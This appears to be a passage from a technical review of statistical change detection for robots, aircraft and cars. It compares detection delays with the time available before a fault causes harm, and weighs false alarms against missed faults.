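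In a separate laboratory test, five valves of the same model could mostly be told apart by their timings, so an engineer who replaces a valve, even with one of the same model, would probably have to recalibrate the detector. Ageing also changes the timings, so a detector with fixed settings might eventually raise alarms about harmless wear.

### Why the time of a real change is seldom known

Domberg and Schildbach knew when they put the socks on, and Ahmed and colleagues knew when each attack began, but in ordinary use people often discover a fault long after it starts. If a technician who inspects a robot once a week finds a stripped gear, it could have failed at any time since the last inspection. A guess that it failed halfway through the week would be off by 42 hours on average, so nobody could tell from the record whether an alarm came ten seconds or ten hours after the fault.

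Ahmed and colleagues instead estimate the start of the change from the detector itself, using the last time the CUSUM was at zero before the alarm. If the sum is at zero when the change happens, the Brownian approximation puts its last zero about 1/D readings later on average, where D is the KL divergence. The estimate would then understate the delay by about 2 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and by about 50 for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

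More seriously, this method gives a start time only to changes that raised an alarm. The average delay therefore leaves out missed changes, and false alarms get a start time as if they were real changes. Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers choose the change-point. When Li and colleagues simulated a change at step 50 of 100, most of their estimates fell near step 50, but estimates from the intern data can't be checked this way.

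False alarms are easier to measure because nobody has to know when a change happened. A long record of normal operation is enough if it contains no unnoticed faults. Three days without an alarm would show with 95% confidence that the mean time to false alarm is more than a day.

Detection delays could also be easier to measure for software agents, because a website's release log can record exactly when a new version went live. The time would be less clear if the site released it to a few users at a time. The studies above cover robots, people and plant equipment, so they don't measure delays or false-alarm rates for software agents whose tools or websites change.

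## Whether an alarm comes in time to prevent harm

An alarm prevents harm only if there is still time to act on it. Once a fault begins, the detector has to raise the alarm, software or an operator has to decide what to do, and the fallback has to take effect, all before the system leaves its safe region. A detection delay of 2.7 seconds could be short enough for a pump that is wearing out but too long for a robot about to hit a wall.

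### The last moment at which a fallback works

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones. From a recoverable state, the fallback controller can bring the system back without it leaving the safe set. A system can be safe for the moment but already beyond recovery, and an alarm raised then comes too late for the fallback to keep it safe. The paper also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it can't undo what that controller did.

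If a delivery robot's planned path runs 0.7 m from a wall and stopping can carry it another 0.2 m towards the wall, the robot is recoverable only while it is within 0.5 m of its path. This distance is its safety margin, m. Because the margin already allows for the stopping distance, only detection and the decision to stop have to happen before the robot drifts 0.5 m.

A fault can also shrink the margin. If worn brakes double the stopping distance to 0.4 m, the robot has only 0.3 m left, so a deadline based on the margin measured with good brakes will be too late.

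### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Suppose the fault makes the robot drift sideways at a speed d that its world model does not predict. Errors often feed on themselves, as when a leaning robot tips faster the further it leans. If every metre of error adds L metres per second to the drift, the distance y from the planned path follows

dy/dt = Ly + d, with y = 0 when the fault begins.

(L here is a growth rate, not a log-likelihood ratio.) The solution is y = (d/L)(e^(Lt) − 1), which reaches the margin m after

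tolerable time = (1/L) log(1 + Lm/d).

With L = 1 per second, d = 0.2 m/s and m = 0.5 m, the tolerable time is 1.25 seconds. If the noise in the residual also has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation. In the standard example, CUSUM takes 2.7 seconds on average to detect a shift of this size, so the average alarm comes more than a second too late.

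Lowering the threshold until the average delay is 1.25 seconds, or 12.5 readings, would cause a false alarm about every 52 seconds by the simple formula. The Brownian approximation gives a longer interval, but still less than five minutes. Roughly four alarms in ten would also take longer than the average and come too late. If the decision took another 0.2 seconds, the threshold would have to be lower still, and the simple formula would give a false alarm every 19 seconds.

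More frequent readings could make the alarm come sooner. At fifty readings a second, CUSUM would detect the same shift in about 0.6 seconds with one false alarm a day, provided that the noise in successive readings is still independent. That becomes less likely as the readings get closer together. Infrequent readings can rule out a timely alarm. Yang's detector raised its alarms 200 to 1,000 frames after the change. At fifty frames a second, it gets only one value every two seconds, so no threshold would let it reliably meet a deadline of 1.25 seconds.

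### Why small faults can be caught too late

A smaller fault takes longer to do harm, but it takes longer still to detect. The tolerable time grows at most in proportion to 1/d, while the detection delay grows in proportion to 1/d². These are the figures for the same robot, with CUSUM tuned to each fault and one false alarm a day:

| Unpredicted drift | Shift in the residual (standard deviations) | Tolerable time, L = 1 | Tolerable time if errors do not grow | Average detection delay |
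|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 4 | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.4 m/s | 2 | 0.8 s | 1.25 s | 0.7 s |
| 0.2 m/s | 1 | 1.25 s | 2.5 s | 2.7 s |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1.8 s | 5 s | 11 s |
| 0.04 m/s | 0.2 | 2.6 s | 12.5 s | 68 s |

The detector catches the violent faults in time but not the mild ones. When errors compound, mild faults are even harder to catch in time than the 1/d rule suggests, because the tolerable time then increases only with the logarithm of 1/d. The figures in the table are for uncorrected drift, so they are too pessimistic for a robot that steers back towards its path.

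### Counting a late alarm as a miss

Quickest-detection theory minimises the average delay because it grew out of factory quality control. Nikiforov (2024), in *Reliable detection of unknown transient change profile by the FMA test*, explains that a factory goes through many cycles of fault and repair, so short delays offset long ones and the average determines the cost. For a robot, detecting one fault early does not make up for detecting the next too late to avoid hitting a wall.

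Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017), in *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile of Finite Duration*, therefore use a different criterion. They had applied an earlier version to monitoring drinking water, in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*. If the deadline is n readings, the change comes at reading k and the alarm at T, the aim is to minimise the largest value over k of

P(T − k + 1 > n | T ≥ k),

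while keeping the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of N readings below α. An alarm after the deadline counts as a miss. Statisticians call this transient-change detection, because the same mathematics covers a signal that disappears after n readings.

The finite moving average (FMA) test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last n readings and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. It is derived from a CUSUM test limited to the last n readings, with a separate threshold for each possible starting time of the change. Optimising bounds on that test's two error probabilities makes every threshold infinite except the one for the full n readings, which leaves the FMA test. An alarm just before the deadline counts for as much as an instant one, so the chance of an earlier alarm from a shorter sum doesn't justify the added risk of false alarms.

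For a shift of θ standard deviations in normal residuals, Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022), in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, give the bound

P(miss) ≤ Φ(z − θ√n),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the threshold in standard deviations, chosen so that Φ(z) = (1 − α)^(1/N). At ten readings a second, z = 4.72 is enough to keep false alarms to one a day. The bound then gives:

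| Deadline | Misses for a shift of 1 | Misses for a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 readings (1.2 s) | 90% | 1.4% |
| 27 readings (2.7 s) | 32% | almost none |
| 50 readings (5.0 s) | 1% | almost none |

The robot would need about 5 seconds to reliably detect a shift of one standard deviation, but it has only 1.25 seconds. It could reliably detect a shift in that time if the shift were twice as large.

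CUSUM has guarantees of this kind too. *OT-DETECT* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on control systems, derives a number of readings that is enough for a CUSUM-type detector to catch a change with at least a chosen probability. By the same argument, ordinary CUSUM in the standard example has at least a 99% chance of detecting a one-standard-deviation shift within 83 readings, whereas the FMA bound guarantees the same chance within 50. Much of this gap may arise because the CUSUM bound is loose. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) gives the tightness of the FMA bounds as one reason to use that test. Egea-Roca and colleagues also simulated a shift of half a standard deviation a million times, with a deadline of 100 readings, and the FMA test missed fewer changes than a windowed CUSUM.

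Nobody has proved that the FMA test is the best possible for a deadline of more than one reading. The best test is a threshold on each reading alone when the deadline is one reading, and CUSUM when there is no deadline. If the deadline is random, with the same chance ρ of arriving at every reading, the optimal rule in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) is a CUSUM that subtracts |log(1 − ρ)| from the evidence in each reading. For an average deadline of 12.5 readings, the amount subtracted is only 0.08, while the evidence from a one-standard-deviation shift averages 0.5 per reading.

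One practical weakness of the FMA test is that it uses only readings from a window as long as the deadline. With a window of 12 readings, it would take an hour or more to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which a CUSUM tuned to that shift detects in about a minute. A robot for which a late alarm is better than none should run both tests.

The other weakness is that the designer must specify in advance how the shift develops over time. Nikiforov shows that a wrong guess wastes part of the evidence. If the designer assumes a constant shift but the real one rises steadily over six readings, the test performs as if the shift were 10% smaller. If the real shift changes sign halfway, as it might over a walking robot's stride, its contributions to the sum can cancel completely. Squaring the residuals before adding them removes the need to guess, but it raises the smallest detectable shift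 from about 2.0 to 2.5 standard deviations, given the 12-reading deadline and 1% of faults missed.

The original bounds also applied only to faults that begin after the first n readings. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* removes that restriction, which matters for a robot that develops a fault soon after being switched on.

### Time limits for aircraft and cars

Aircraft navigation has used explicit deadlines for decades. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines the alert limit as the largest position error allowed without an alert, and the time to alert as the longest allowed time between the system going out of tolerance and the alert. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit, and many users of the term count only errors that outlast the time to alert. Navipedia also lists requirements for different phases of flight, including these:

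| Phase | Time to alert | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route (least strict) | 5 minutes | 4 nautical miles | none | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Non-precision approach | 10 seconds | 0.3 nautical miles | none | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 6 seconds | 40 m | 10–15 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

The European satellite service EGNOS meets the six-second limit, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*. The deadline depends partly on equipment delays, the crew's reaction time and the alert limits, according to Nikiforov.

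Egea-Roca and colleagues apply the FMA test to a simplified version of this problem, in which a receiver checks its satellite signals once a second during a 150-second approach. The receiver is allowed to raise a false alarm in at most 2 approaches in 100,000 and miss at most 8 faults in 10,000. With a deadline of six readings, the FMA test meets both requirements for shifts of at least 3.4 standard deviations. A test that uses separate blocks of three readings needs a shift of 4.7 standard deviations, because a fault that begins partway through a block usually goes undetected until the next one. Neither test is guaranteed to catch smaller faults, so the alert limits have to be wide enough for those faults to be harmless.

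The integrity risk is much smaller than the detector's miss probability because faults are rare. A detector that misses 8 faults in 10,000 would meet a target of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach if at most one approach in 4,000 had a fault. A robot maker could set a target the same way, but would need a reliable estimate of how often faults occur.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, uses a fault-tolerant time interval, defined as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (quoted in Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). This interval starts at the fault, whereas in aviation the clock starts only when the error has gone out of tolerance, so the time a slow drift takes to get there doesn't count. The car's interval also has to include the response. The chip maker Texas Instruments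 tells designers that a microcontroller must both detect a fault and reach a safe state within it.

The time available to prevent harm can be very short. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, allow 200 milliseconds for a BMW automated driving system to switch to a working backup. A detector of prediction errors that takes ten readings a second would get two in that time. The BMW system switches without such a detector because its components report their own failures and notice when another component stops sending signals. The researchers checked the switching logic exhaustively for a limited set of failure combinations and found errors that other analyses would have overlooked. Their check doesn't show how quickly the system would notice a brake that had weakened but not failed.

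Car makers also have trouble setting the interval. Jones and colleagues say that engineers can record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. They propose scoring the hazard from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed and road conditions, and counting it as having begun when it reaches a chosen score. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that the standard calls for engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

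*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system, by injecting faults into it. The first alert came an average of 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the scenario, which is longer than the average driver's reaction time. But these averages leave out the roughly 30% of hazardous cases in which there was no alert.

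### Fallbacks that a monitor can trigger

Researchers have begun to test monitors together with the fallbacks they trigger. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking humanoid to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot can't recover, or when the prediction is very uncertain. Switching reduced falls at every push strength tested, and helped most when the walking controller had heavy sensor noise and blackouts. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking.

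Under the hardest pushes, the monitor confidently predicted failure an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That is probably too late to prevent the fall, but the researchers suggest using the time for a fallback that reduces the harm, such as a softer fall. The tests were mostly of recovery from pushes, so they don't show how soon the monitor would react to a weakened motor.

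*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials in which a real robot packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The robot made no needless recoveries, but with only 40 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for packing but would use up the whole interval that BMW's system allows.

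Some newer systems work out a fallback during operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) surveys several, including FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to propose fallback goals and then plans a path that avoids known kinds of failure. This could produce a sensible response to a situation nobody foresaw, but planning uses up some of the time available to prevent harm. The survey also describes a learned controller with a switch that calculates which states the system could reach in the near future and hands over to a safety controller if any are unsafe. The calculation needs a model of the dynamics, so a shift in the dynamics can make it wrong just when the system needs it.

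*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence. Most formal safety methods prove that the system never leaves a safe set under its usual controller, which requires a trustworthy model throughout that set. The paper proves such a property only for a recovery mode and lets the usual controller be as aggressive or experimental as the designer likes. This approach makes sense when the recovery mode is much simpler than the task. But the proof still has to hold for the damaged robot, and a motor fault affects both the usual controller and the recovery mode.

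### What needless stops cost

Stopping looks like the safest response to a doubtful alarm. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists it first among four fallbacks, followed by backing up to the last state that offered a safe action, searching for a new plan, and asking a human operator to take over. The paper also warns that a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful, and recommends reporting both the collision rate and how often each fallback is used.

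A needless stop can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind, and a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-stride. In the safety goals that Schmid and colleagues use, preventing a false deactivation of the driving system has the standard's strictest safety level, the same as activating the backup after a real failure.

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) chooses the threshold by weighing the damage done during the delay against the cost of false alarms. The same can be done with a deadline. Let C be the cost of a false alarm divided by the expected cost per reading of missing every fault, and let s = θ√n. Minimising the total cost with the FMA bounds gives a threshold of

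z = s/2 + (log C)/s.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and shifts the residual by two standard deviations, the alarm must come within 12 readings, and a collision is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. The best threshold then gives a false alarm about every 16 hours and misses about 1.1% of faults. If a collision is as bad as a million needless stops, the best threshold gives a false alarm about every 49 minutes and misses 0.16% of faults. Allowing only one false alarm a day is therefore not always cautious.

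False alarms are a bigger problem in a fleet. If 1,000 robots each have one false alarm a day, their operator gets one every 86 seconds on average. If each robot also has a real fault once every 1,000 hours, the fleet has 24 real faults a day, so only about one alarm in 43 is real. Operators may well start to ignore alarms when so few are real.

Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm a day raises each robot's CUSUM threshold by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which increases the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 27 to 41 readings. With a 12-reading deadline, the FMA test's bound on missed two-standard-deviation faults rises from 1.4% to 17%. It would be better to keep the sensitive threshold for a minor automatic response, such as slowing down, and to call the operator only at the higher threshold.

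These figures treat the robots' false alarms as independent, but a cold morning or a faulty software update could bias every robot's world model at once and stop the entire fleet. In a hospital or on a busy street, that might do more harm than any single fault.

### Protection before the alarm

Robust control can protect the robot during the delay. A robust controller is designed to keep working under a whole range of dynamics, so it doesn't have to know that anything has changed. Suppose the delivery robot's steering corrects its position at a rate of r per second. The error then follows

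dy/dt = d − ry,

and never exceeds d/r. With r = 1 and the same margin of 0.5 m, no drift below 0.5 m/s can ever take the robot out of its recoverable region, whether or not the detector notices it. A drift of 0.6 m/s takes 1.8 seconds to do so, and CUSUM detects it in about 0.3 seconds on average, since it is a shift of three standard deviations. Robust control handles the small faults that the detector finds too late, and the detector handles the large faults that the controller cannot absorb.

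This protection has drawbacks. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* points out that filters which keep a system away from the edge of its safe set also reduce its performance. Danesh and Fern note that robust control covers only certain classes of variation, while real environments can change in ways nobody anticipated. A steering fault could reduce r to zero, and a drift of 0.1 m/s would then use up the margin in 5 seconds, less than half the time CUSUM needs to detect it.
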